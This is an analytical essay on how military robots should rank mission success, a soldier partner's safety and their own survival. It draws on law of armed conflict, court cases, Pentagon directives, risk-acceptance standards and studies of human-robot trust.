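# Mission success or the soldier's survival: setting a military robot's priorities

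## What a military robot may have to choose between

A military robot is a powered machine that senses its surroundings, works out a response and acts on it, with its own software making at least some of the decisions. This roughly follows the definition in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's research office. Armies buy these robots largely to keep people out of danger, but many of them work close to soldiers. The robot's task, the safety of the soldier beside it and the robot's own survival sometimes conflict. A priority order is the stated ranking of the three for those situations.

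A team may have to search a row of buildings for gunmen quickly. A small drone scans each building and reports the chance that someone armed is inside. The soldier can then walk straight in or wait for an armoured robot to drive up and go in first. The robot protects the soldier but slows the search at every door. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) simulated this scene on a computer for 54 students. Using the robot delayed them by about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced their health points.

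### Three goals and the conflicts between them

The mission is the task the commander has assigned to the team, including its purpose and time limit. Here, the team must search every building before the deadline. The partner is the soldier, or small group of soldiers, working directly with the robot. Self-preservation is any rule or weight that makes the robot avoid being damaged or lost. A weight is a number that sets how much one goal counts against another in the robot's calculation. The students' simulation had no self-preservation, which ranked the robot last. Its score counted only the soldier's health and time, so the armoured robot could absorb any amount of fire without lowering the score.

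The robot faces a conflict between mission and partner at each door, and the same conflict can arise on the move. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, describes a simulated patrol in which a robot led the way and the team ran into a hazard. In one version, the robot then explained that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

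Protecting the soldier conflicts with protecting the robot when the soldier lies wounded under fire and the robot may be destroyed on the trip to fetch him. Murdoch (2026) reported in *Four ground robots for one evacuation* that Ukrainian robots on such trips come under intense drone and artillery attack. A robot that gave heavy weight to its own survival would turn back and leave the soldier behind.

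The choice between completing the mission and preserving the robot can be simple. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) describes a Ukrainian attack north of Lyman in which heavy drones dropped "kamikaze" ground robots ten kilometres behind the Russian lines. Such a robot completes its task by destroying itself, so any self-preservation beyond what it needs to reach the target would be a defect.

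These pairs overlap more than this suggests. An armoured robot that burns out in the third building cannot shield anyone in the fourth, so a soldier with many buildings left to search has his own reason to want the robot to be careful. So does a casualty on board. War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* notes that losing a ground robot does not cause another casualty. That is true when the robot carries water and batteries, but not when it carries a wounded person. A drone struck the robot that carried a wounded man out near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a journey of about 12 kilometres each way. He survived, but on the return trip his safety depended almost entirely on the robot's.

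### Who chooses when a robot chooses

A robot chooses only in the sense that its software selects one action over another. Kox and colleagues point out that an artificial agent has no intentions of its own, and that how it handles a trade-off reflects its developers' intentions and preferences. How much the developers decide depends on how the robot and the soldier divide the work. In the building search, they could divide it in four ways.

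| Mode | Who selects the action | What the designer settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A soldier steers the armoured robot by radio | What the operator can see, and what the robot does if the signal drops |
| Recommendation | Software proposes sending the robot or walking in; the soldier decides | The weights behind each proposal |
| Supervised autonomy | The robot drives to the door unless a soldier stops it | The weights, and how long the soldier has to object |
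| Independent action | The robot selects and acts with nobody watching | The whole priority order, exceptions included |

The designer's responsibility grows from the top of the table to the bottom, though one machine can fit several rows. Lin and colleagues give the example of the Predator drone, which people fly remotely but which handles some decisions, such as navigation, on its own. Their definition of a robot excludes a vehicle that depends on its operator for everything. Soldiers and newspapers still call such a vehicle a robot, and it still needs a rule for what to do when it loses its signal.

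A robot that only makes recommendations can still influence the soldier, who keeps the final say. In the Michigan simulation, software advised the student at each building whether to use the armoured robot. In the first experiment, the software started with a good estimate of what people like the participants preferred, and they followed its advice at about 36 of 40 buildings. In the second, it started without that estimate, and Bhat and Shi found that participants followed its advice at about 28 buildings when it kept to its own weights and at about 36 when it learned and adopted theirs.

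Agreement of this kind does not prove influence, since a student may have wanted the armoured robot anyway. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for influence by making a robot's advice random. Participants in a mock drone strike judged whether an image had shown enemies or civilians, heard the robot's opinion, then judged again. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% on first judgements to 53.8% after disagreement. The task was deliberately hard and participants never learned whether they had been right, so a soldier who can see the building for himself would probably defer to a robot less often.

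Advice also sways people on whose life to risk. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 US military cadets a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians', after the cadets had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. About half changed their answer on the adviser's recommendation, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The new answers were not firmly held, since 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed theirs did so again when the adviser recommended the opposite. But a soldier at a door gets one recommendation and acts on it, so whoever set the weights behind that recommendation has influenced the soldier's choice.

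Under supervised autonomy, the robot's designers make more of the decision in advance, and how much more depends on how closely the supervisor is watching. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual research set-up, in which the human supervisor can watch the robot and interrupt it or get on with a task of their own. A supervisor who is busy clearing the next room has the authority to interrupt but can't use it in practice, so the robot is acting independently during that time, even if its manual calls the mode supervised.

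### The machines that face the problem in 2026

Most of the debate is about armed robots, but they are a minority. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study for the Dutch defence ministry, reports that 30% of the some 500 military robotic systems then known worldwide had a role in the use of force. The count predates the war in Ukraine, and the share may well have changed since. An unarmed robot can also get a soldier killed by arriving late or taking the wrong road.

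Bomb-disposal robots have faced the problem longest. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, which had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs by 2007. An operator steers the robot from a distance, and everyone involved would rather lose it than a technician. That ranking becomes harder to apply when the robot breaks down beside the bomb, because a person then has to walk up in its place. A slightly more cautious robot might have spared the technician that walk.

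Ground robots that carry supplies and wounded soldiers are now the most visible case. The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 25,143 trips in August 2026 alone (*112,000 missions since start of year*). *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes them as remotely controlled vehicles that began with evacuation and resupply and increasingly take part in assaults. One vehicle may do several of these jobs. According to *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (Defense News, 2026), the class of robot that hauls ammunition also brings back the wounded and has begun to collect civilians, sometimes within the same week. If only one robot is free, and one position is short of ammunition while another has a casualty, the dispatcher has to choose between the mission and the wounded soldier.

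The other two kinds of robot operate in the air. One is the drone that accompanies a crewed fighter, and the question is whether it should draw a missile away from the pilot even if the drone is destroyed. The other is the automatic safety system in a cockpit, such as the one that pulls an F-16 up when it is about to hit the ground. It takes control from the pilot it protects, who may be flying low on purpose.

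### Asimov's three laws

The best-known priority order for robots comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The third requires it to protect its own existence as far as the first two allow. As written, the laws are a strict ranking, in which a lower goal counts only when the options tie on every higher one. Asimov wrote many stories about how this ranking fails. In "Runaround", a casually worded order and an unusually strong third law cancel out, so the robot circles a pool of selenium without reaching it while the two men who need the selenium to survive wait.

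Asimov's laws, as written, cannot govern a military robot. The first law protects every human, including the enemy, so Lin and colleagues call the laws "simply inapplicable" to robots that may have to use lethal force. The law is hardly more suitable for a supply robot if delivering ammunition counts as contributing to harm. The first law also ignores degrees of risk. Every building in the row might contain a gunman, so a robot that may not let a human come to harm through inaction would have to insist on going in first whether the chance was 1% or 90%, regardless of the deadline. Removing the clause about inaction would create a different problem. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a robot could then start an automatic firing sequence and let it continue as a bystander wandered into the line of fire. The second law puts obedience above the robot's survival but treats all orders alike.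 An order to fetch water and an order to hold a bridge until a battalion has crossed both give way to preventing any harm to a soldier, and both take priority over saving the robot. The laws don't allow the purpose of one order to justify more risk to a soldier than the purpose of another, a judgement commanders make all the time.

### Why somebody has to choose beforehand

There is a good argument for leaving the choice to a person on the spot when there is time and a working radio link, though a robot may have neither. That person knows things no designer could foresee. Officers are aware that no rules of engagement cover every situation, as Lin and colleagues note, and in complex situations much depends on the soldier's own judgement.

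The older problem is that there may be too little time for a human to decide. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal observe that armed forces have used supervised and fully autonomous systems most often where events move too fast for people to decide and react. For example, nobody can consult a pilot who has blacked out a few seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground.

Links to ground robots fail too. tportal's *Ukrajina u ovome debelo tuče Rusiju*, a Croatian article on Russian ground robots, describes trials in Syria of the Uran-9, a heavily armed robot the size of a fighting vehicle. Among buildings, its radio link reached only 300 to 500 metres and often broke, sometimes for a minute and sometimes for an hour and a half. The robot near Pokrovsk also lost contact briefly after the drone hit it, with the wounded man aboard.

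What a robot does when it loses its signal depends on a setting, and every available setting favours somebody. If the robot is on its way to a casualty and stops, its owners can probably find it again, but the casualty keeps waiting. If it drives back the way it came, it saves itself at his expense. If it carries on, it may reach him, or it may run onto a mine that an operator would have steered around. Once he is on board, the same settings have different effects. Stopping leaves him in the open under enemy drones, and driving home may be the best thing for him. An engineer who selects "stop" because it is the tidiest behaviour on a test range has ranked the three goals, probably without noticing. The engineer cannot leave the question open, because the robot will do something when the link drops, even if it only stands still.

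The first step in choosing a military robot's priorities deliberately is to establish who may rank them and how much of the ranking law and military doctrine have already fixed. Someone then has to justify a ranking for whatever remains open, quantify the risk that the robot's human partner may bear, and write both into software. The robot's own survival has to be considered separately, because losing it can matter little on the way out but kill a passenger on the way back. The soldiers who work with the robot then have to learn what it will put first, and testers have to check whether it follows those priorities.

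## Who sets the priorities, and what law and doctrine already settle

A robot cannot answer for how it ranks the mission, its partner and itself, so the people who set the ranking have to. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) argue in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* that punishing a robot would achieve nothing, because it does not care what happens to it. It would also be hard to decide which robot to punish, since an identical copy behaves the same way and a software update changes the robot that acted. They therefore trace a robot's behaviour back to the people who designed it, programmed it and set it in motion.

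Many people share responsibility for setting a military robot's priorities. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues that no single person makes a military decision, and that a machine may carry out a moral decision people made earlier, as a guided torpedo does when it hits its target. The paper finds the case less clear for a mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, because nobody chose the particular ship. A robot's priorities are more like the mine, since whoever sets them does not know which soldiers they will affect. That person needs to foresee roughly what the priorities will lead to and have the authority to impose the resulting risk. Legislatures, courts, armed services, commanders, designers and partners each hold some of that authority.

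### What the law of war fixes

Legislatures mostly regulate what a robot may do to people. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Such a rule does not address the risk a soldier still bears when working beside an unarmed robot.

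States have settled more through the law of armed conflict. Its main modern text on attacks is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has not ratified, though it accepts many of the rules as binding custom. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target.

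Distinction is an absolute constraint, so a robot may not treat civilians as targets, even to save time or soldiers' lives. Proportionality involves weighing harm against military advantage, but only civilian harm counts, not the deaths of the attacker's own soldiers.

None of these rules ranks a soldier's life against his own side's mission. A commander may lawfully order a squad to hold a bridge even if some of them will probably die, or give up the bridge to save them. The law comes closest to a ranking in its rules on the wounded. The First Geneva Convention (1949) obliges each side to take all possible measures, without delay, to search for and collect them. The word "possible" leaves room for a commander who needs his only robot to carry ammunition, but he cannot ignore the casualty's claim to rescue. The convention also allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first,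 so software that helps sort the wounded may not favour its own side.

The rules are less helpful when soldiers, civilians and the mission all compete. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an American colonel's account of Taliban fighters shooting from the roof of a small apartment building that may have had families inside. The soldiers could call in artillery or an air strike, approach and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Proportionality would rule out the air strike if the soldiers knew that enough civilians were inside, so the researchers slightly overstate the case when they conclude that distinction and proportionality offer little guidance there. But the soldiers did not know, and how much extra danger soldiers should accept for civilians' sake is then largely a moral question.

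### What a state owes its own soldiers

Courts have come closer to addressing the partner's safety. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims by soldiers and bereaved families over the war in Iraq. Some claims arose from an incident near Basra in March 2003, when one British Challenger 2 tank fired on another, killing two soldiers and injuring others. The claimants argued that the ministry should have fitted equipment for identifying friendly vehicles and trained crews better to recognise them. Other families sued over the deaths of Private Phillip Hewett in 2005 and Private Lee Ellis in 2006, who were killed by roadside bombs while travelling in Snatch Land Rovers, a type of lightly armoured patrol vehicle. They argued that the ministry should have provided better protection.

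The court refused the ministry's request to dismiss the claims before trial. All seven justices held that the European Convention on Human Rights covered British soldiers serving in Iraq. They voted four to three to let the negligence claims and the claims under the convention's right to life go forward.

The ministry had relied on combat immunity, a doctrine that bars negligence claims over actions during fighting. Lord Hope, writing for the majority, read it narrowly, as covering actual or imminent hostilities but not earlier decisions about equipment and training, which officials had time to think through. He also warned judges against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces. Political decisions about procurement, and decisions by commanders in contact with the enemy, would normally fall outside the right-to-life claim. Between those extremes, the outcome would depend on the facts.

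The ruling did not find the ministry liable, though in 2017 the defence secretary apologised to Hewett's mother for the delay in introducing better-protected vehicles. A 2016 government proposal to widen combat immunity by statute never became law. Parliament instead passed the Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021, which sets a final limit of six years for claims over death or injury in overseas operations, counted from the event or from when the claimant learned the relevant facts. The limit applies to claims by soldiers as well as by foreign civilians.

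A weight in a robot's software is more like the missing tank equipment than an order under fire, because somebody sets it months ahead, with time to consult. On the reasoning in *Smith*, a British family would have a fair chance of getting a claim about that weight to trial. A commander who changed it during a firefight would have much stronger protection.

American soldiers, by contrast, cannot sue their government for negligence over injuries that arise from their service, under *Feres v United States* (1950). Their families may try suing the manufacturer, as the father of a Marine helicopter pilot did after his son drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The US Supreme Court's ruling in that case, *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), gave contractors a defence with three conditions: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment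 met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. A contractor who chose a weight without any official's approval could find that defence hard to use.

### Directive 3000.09 and its limits

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Gallego's office. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No public report of a new edition seems to have appeared by early December, so the January 2023 edition is the latest known text, though readers who rely on it may want to confirm that it is still in force.

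The 2023 edition is meant to let commanders and operators exercise what the U.S. Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists further requirements. Systems must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must stop or get more input from the operator. A system must also be tested again if the way it operates changes, including through machine learning. An armed robot that adjusted its weights to suit each partner, as the software in the Michigan building search did, would probably need retesting.

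Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a system before formal development. The system needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

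These requirements protect the soldier working alongside a robot only indirectly. The directive's 2023 edition does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as robots that carry ammunition and stretchers. It also exempts from senior review some human-supervised weapons that defend an uncrewed vehicle against objects such as incoming drones. A robot's armed self-defence can therefore get lighter scrutiny than other autonomous uses of force. For the weapons it covers, the directive mainly addresses who decides to use force, and no clause sets a maximum risk to the soldier alongside. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the danger to servicemembers if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing.

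### The armed service and the risk table

The armed service writes the requirements a robot must meet and decides who may accept the danger that remains. In risk acceptance, an official with the authority to do so formally decides to proceed with a known remaining risk. For equipment, the US military uses the system-safety standard MIL-STD-882. Its 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability over the life of an item. The grid below also shows which official must sign when the accident could kill someone.

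| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic: death or permanent total disability | Critical: permanent partial disability | Marginal: lost working days | Negligible: lesser injury | Who signs for a risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium | The service's acquisition executive |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium | The service's acquisition executive |
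| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low | The service's acquisition executive |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low | The program executive officer |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | The program manager |

The standard also counts damage to property and the environment. Its numerical bands are guidance that a programme can adapt. Suppose engineers estimate a 1 in 500 chance that a supply robot will reverse over and kill a soldier during its working life. That is a high risk, which the service's top acquisition official must sign for. If better sensors cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, the risk becomes serious, and the program executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, may sign. A possible death never rates as low unless the designers eliminate the hazard altogether. Before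 anyone exposes soldiers to a high or serious risk, a representative of the users must also formally concur, which gives the soldiers' side a say.

Past failures are a poor guide to how likely software is to fail. The standard therefore bases the amount of checking on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that acts with no chance for anyone to intervene gets the most checking, and software that only informs an operator gets less.

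The Army has a separate procedure for operations, set out in ATP 5-19, *Risk Management* (2021). Leaders identify a mission's hazards, assess them, choose controls and decide whether to accept the remaining risk, then put the controls in place and supervise them. Their grid also rates risk by severity and probability, but its scale runs from low to extremely high. The risk is extremely high if a death is likely, and still high if a death would seldom happen. Two of the manual's principles are to accept no unnecessary risk and to make each decision at the appropriate level. A company commander who finds more risk than he has authority to accept must reduce it or send the decision up the chain of command.

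MIL-STD-882 covers mishaps, which it defines as events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage, while ATP 5-19 also covers what the enemy may do. If a robot runs over a soldier and kills him, his death clearly falls under MIL-STD-882. But if he dies because the robot advised him to walk into a room with a gunman, an engineer could reasonably exclude it as a combat death.

The US military is also reorganising the offices that hold these powers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a command that would start work by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army is appointing an acquisition executive for autonomy and wants to speed up the fielding of teams of crewed and uncrewed systems by fiscal year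 2028. During these changes, one office could set a robot's requirements and another, created after design work began, could accept its risks.

There is also pressure to speed up approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes new counter-drone rules under which commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and any refusal needs a signed explanation. Delay can kill soldiers who are waiting for protection, but if armies extend this approach to robot partners, they should require an equally clear signature from whoever gives approval.

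### Commander's intent

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which subordinates use to guide decisions when plans fail. Army doctrine on mission command pairs it with disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk. A commander might tell a squad to clear a row of buildings by four o'clock so that a convoy can pass before dark, and to accept delay rather than casualties until three. The squad leader can use that guidance to decide what to do at a door the order didn't mention. If he hears the convoy has turned back, he knows he no longer needs to hurry.

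A robot with fixed weights does not make that inference. Somebody has to translate the intent into settings, such as a maximum risk to the partner before three o'clock and a higher one afterwards, and into an instruction for what to do if the convoy turns back. The commander chooses these within the limits set by law and the service. He can decide how urgent the task is, how much danger to the partner it justifies and whether he is willing to lose the robot. His authority covers his own operation, so a setting he chose for one urgent mission should not become the default for every unit that uses the robot.

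Commanders already answer for subordinates they cannot control from minute to minute. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, compares a lethal robot to a Marine whose company commander still carries a moral burden, and sometimes legal liability, for what the Marine does on his own. His argument is theoretical and concerns the killing of others more than danger to the squad. The comparison is also imperfect because a company commander has trained with his Marines and can ask a sergeant how one of them behaves under pressure. To learn how a robot weighs its priorities, he needs a usable account from its designer.

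Doctrine may leave commanders less time to correct a robot as it acts. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisages a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It concerns the choice of targets, but the same shift in a robot partner would make the settings the commander approved beforehand more important.

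### What designers and partners can decide

Designers can legitimately decide how to implement a ranking of priorities that others have approved. They choose the sensors and the calculation, and they can best show what a setting will do. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules in force since September 2026, Pentagon developers remain fully accountable for code that AI helps them write, and people must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers are therefore accountable for whether the software works correctly, but this does not give them authority to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a given risk to a soldier.

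The soldier working with the robot knows the work and bears the danger, but he cannot set its priorities alone, because the mission also matters to other people. He can say which risks seem reasonable and choose within the range his commander allows. Van Diggelen and colleagues tried to use soldiers' knowledge in designing a robot team for the Dutch defence ministry. They invited eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual mission in a fictional country after an explosion in a block of flats. The scenario had teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. One team searched for victims, while another covertly gathered intelligence on possible attackers.

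A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake. They named the values, and the researchers arranged them in a map with separate layers for the mission, the robot and the interaction between the two. The mission layer included justice, peace and the safety of civilians and troops. The soldiers wanted the robot to be effective, accurate and reliable, and to explain what it was doing. The values the researchers describe do not include the robot's own survival.

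The soldiers discussed priorities, but the researchers report no agreed ranking. One soldier would always put care above speed. Another, discussing the conflict between civilians' safety and their own, said that if they had wanted to avoid all risk to the troops, they might as well have stayed at home. With only eight participants and one invented mission, the study cannot establish what Dutch soldiers in general would choose, but a designer can use it to identify conflicts to raise with a commander. The soldiers also wanted control over the robot, but not if it meant approving many of its actions, a practical complaint that matters for any priority order. The researchers suggested reducing that workload by settling more decisions in advance, while still allowing late adjustments.

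Deciding in advance may also change what people choose. The Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) summarises experiments by Celso de Melo and colleagues with 1,225 volunteers. Participants faced a computerised driving dilemma in which their own interest conflicted with the group's. Those who programmed an autonomous vehicle ahead of time chose more cooperatively than those who made the decisions as drivers. The researchers attribute this to programming making the selfish short-term reward less prominent. They found the same effect in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars.

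The result applies best to a squad that programs its own robot. De Melo asks, for example, whether a reconnaissance drone should serve the squad's immediate needs or the platoon's overall mission. If the effect holds under fire, a squad that chose beforehand would give the platoon more weight, and might accept more danger for itself. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much danger the mission justifies. The study is weaker evidence about commanders and engineers, because the volunteers programmed vehicles that acted for them, while a commander or engineer sets the risk for somebody else. De Melo notes that people want other people's cars to save the most lives but want their own to protect the driver, which suggests that a programmer's choices depend a good deal on whose life is at risk. The study also used a computer game, which cannot reproduce the fear of being shot.

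### A weight that no commander accepted

The process can fail without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a contract requires a robot team to search 40 buildings within a time limit. In trials the team is too slow because the soldier keeps waiting for the armoured robot. An engineer raises the weight the software gives to time until the team meets the limit. The software now advises the soldier to enter first whenever the chance of a gunman is below 10%.

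If 30 of the 40 buildings fall below that line, with an average 4% chance of a gunman in each, the soldier has about a 71% chance of meeting at least one gunman without the robot in front of him. If one such meeting in five is fatal, the chance that he dies during the search is about 21%. On the MIL-STD-882 grid, a death with a probability above 1 in 10 is a high risk, which the service's acquisition executive would have to sign for. On the Army's grid for operations, it would be at least high.

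Nobody signs off on the figure because nobody sees it. The contractor's safety file covers collisions and battery fires but not the figure, because the software is working as designed. The program manager accepts the risks in that file. The battalion's risk worksheet lists enemy gunmen as a hazard and the armoured robot as the control, assuming the robot will normally go in first. The soldier at the door sees only a recommendation to enter.

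There is some evidence that the requirements for AI systems do not always follow official principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are not binding rules. The survey also did not cover how much weight systems should give to soldiers' lives.

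The missing step in the building search would have taken little effort. The engineer could have reported the change as a 10% threshold, with the expected number of doors and casualties, and the user representative could have passed that report to the people who accept operational risk. A commander with a convoy under fire might have approved the threshold for that search, but with no deadline he would probably have told the soldier to wait for the robot.

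## Arguments for putting the mission first, the partner first, or neither

The law mostly leaves open whether a soldier's life or his own side's mission comes first, so anyone who ranks them for a robot needs a moral argument. Some people would always put the mission first, some would always put the partner first, and others would wait to rank them until a commander knows what the mission is for. These positions are easier to compare if the danger to the partner stays fixed and only the mission's purpose changes.

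Suppose a soldier and a robot are three kilometres short of their destination when a drone wounds him and he can no longer walk. If the robot carries him back at once, he has a 5% chance of dying. If it goes on alone and collects him on its return, the chance is 30%. The mission might be a routine patrol on which the robot only has to photograph a road that another patrol will photograph tomorrow. It might be to deliver blood to twenty wounded soldiers. Or, with the enemy jamming every radio, it might be to warn a battalion of 600 that it is about to drive into an ambush.

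### The case for the mission

The argument for putting the mission first has three premises:

1. A soldier accepts danger as part of his role, and his commanders may order him into it.
2. Other people's lives often depend on the task.
3. An enemy who learns that the robot abandons its task when its partner is in danger can stop the robot by threatening the partner.

The conclusion is that the robot should complete its task and protect its partner only as far as the task allows.

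Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, reports that many people in the armed forces no longer see risk as a defining part of their profession. He thinks restraint in using violence defines soldiers better. Someone who argues for putting the mission first can accept this, because that case depends only on soldiers having known when they joined that they might face danger.

Conscripts, however, did not choose to join. A 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books contrasted Israel's conscripts with professional soldiers, for whom death is an occupational risk. Asa Kasher, a philosopher who wrote the Israeli military's first ethical code, and Amos Yadlin, a former head of its intelligence branch, argue in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016) that even volunteering does not justify every use a state makes of its volunteers. They compare this to slavery, which would be wrong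 even if some people volunteered for it. When a soldier asks what justifies the risk to his life, the state owes him a compelling answer. On the patrol, nobody could justify raising his chance of dying from 5% to 30% for a photograph of a road. A soldier's role therefore commits him to risks that the mission requires, but somebody still has to show that those risks are necessary.

The lives that depend on the task are a stronger reason to go on. If prompt delivery of the blood would save two of the twenty wounded, and the robot has an 80% chance of getting through, going on saves 1.6 lives on average. It also raises the partner's chance of dying by 25 percentage points, an average loss of 0.25 of a life. If the ambush would kill 40 soldiers and the warning has an even chance of arriving in time, going on saves 20 lives on average.

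Some philosophers reject this reasoning because it adds up small chances across many people. They would compare one person's claim with another's. The blood lowers each wounded soldier's chance of dying by 8 percentage points on average, and the warning lowers each battalion member's by about 3, while leaving the partner behind raises his by 25. The partner therefore has more at stake than any other individual, even when a whole battalion is in danger. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, also hold that just-war theory does not simply add up harms. They consider the crucial question about armed autonomous robots to be whether the robots redistribute risk fairly.

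One reply is that somebody sets the robot's priorities before anyone knows who will be lying beside the road. If soldiers take turns walking with the robot, each is safer under a rule that sends the warning on, because he is far more likely to be in the battalion than beside the robot. The reply is weaker if the same few soldiers always walk with it, since they bear the risk and others get most of the benefit. A battalion can check its duty roster to see whether the danger rotates, but whether to add up lives remains a moral disagreement.

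None of this supports a strict ranking that puts the mission first, because under it the smallest gain for the mission outweighs any danger to the partner. In the Second World War the Japanese navy built Kaitens, torpedoes steered by volunteer pilots who had no chance of survival. According to Olsthoorn, the navy sacrificed these pilots for a rather minimal increase in accuracy. A strict mission-first ranking would allow that sacrifice. Most people who put the mission first would probably reject it, but then they need a way to decide when a gain is too small to justify the danger to the partner.

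### Whether an enemy could exploit a protective robot

The argument about the enemy resembles one about protecting civilians. In a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin warned that an army which accepts too many limits for the sake of civilians encourages terrorists to operate among them. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that soldiers who protect civilians have not given up the fight, and that an army's tactics must account for the risks those soldiers accept.

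Unlike a civilian, a robot's partner is already someone the enemy wants to shoot, so a rule that makes the robot protect him gives the enemy little extra reason to attack him. But it does give the enemy a reason to fake a threat. If the robot turns back whenever a drone comes near its partner, one cheap, unarmed drone could stop it from delivering blood to twenty people.

A robot that always continues is predictable too. An enemy who knows it will leave its partner can wound the soldier, wait for the robot to drive off, and then attack again while the soldier has no transport or cover. The argument counts against any rule simple enough for an enemy to work out. Designers can make both tricks harder by having the robot respond to the estimated danger rather than to the presence of a threat, and commanders can keep the danger threshold secret and change it between operations. An army could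 have a team play the enemy in exercises to investigate how quickly a real enemy would learn the rule.

### The case for the partner

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Armies buy robots to keep soldiers out of danger.
2. Nobody may order a person into lethal danger without need.
3. A soldier who accepted his commander's judgement about risk has not thereby accepted a machine's.

It concludes that the robot should protect its partner before it completes its task.

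Sparing soldiers is only one reason for buying robots. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, also list robots' endurance, their speed in processing information and the extra force they give each soldier. Even an army that cared only about sparing soldiers would want to spare as many as possible, including the twenty wounded. That aim favors a robot that reduces deaths across the whole force. On the patrol, such a robot would carry the partner back, but if it had the blood or the warning on board, it would probably leave him.

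The second premise comes from the principle of unnecessary risk, which the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed in 2010 to argue that armies have a duty to use drones. Under this principle, which Olsthoorn quotes in full, someone who orders a person to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal "in some way that cannot be gained via less risky means".

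Because of that exception, the principle does not support a partner-first rule. Under it, a commander should choose the safest of the means that serve the goal equally well. In the Michigan building search, he should send in the armoured robot if the soldier has plenty of time, but if the deadline is close, the 15 seconds saved at each door help achieve the goal and the exception applies. Taken literally, the exception would also apply on the patrol, because going on would get the photograph today and no safer option would. Read this way, the principle ranks the mission strictly first and uses the partner's safety only as a tie-breaker.

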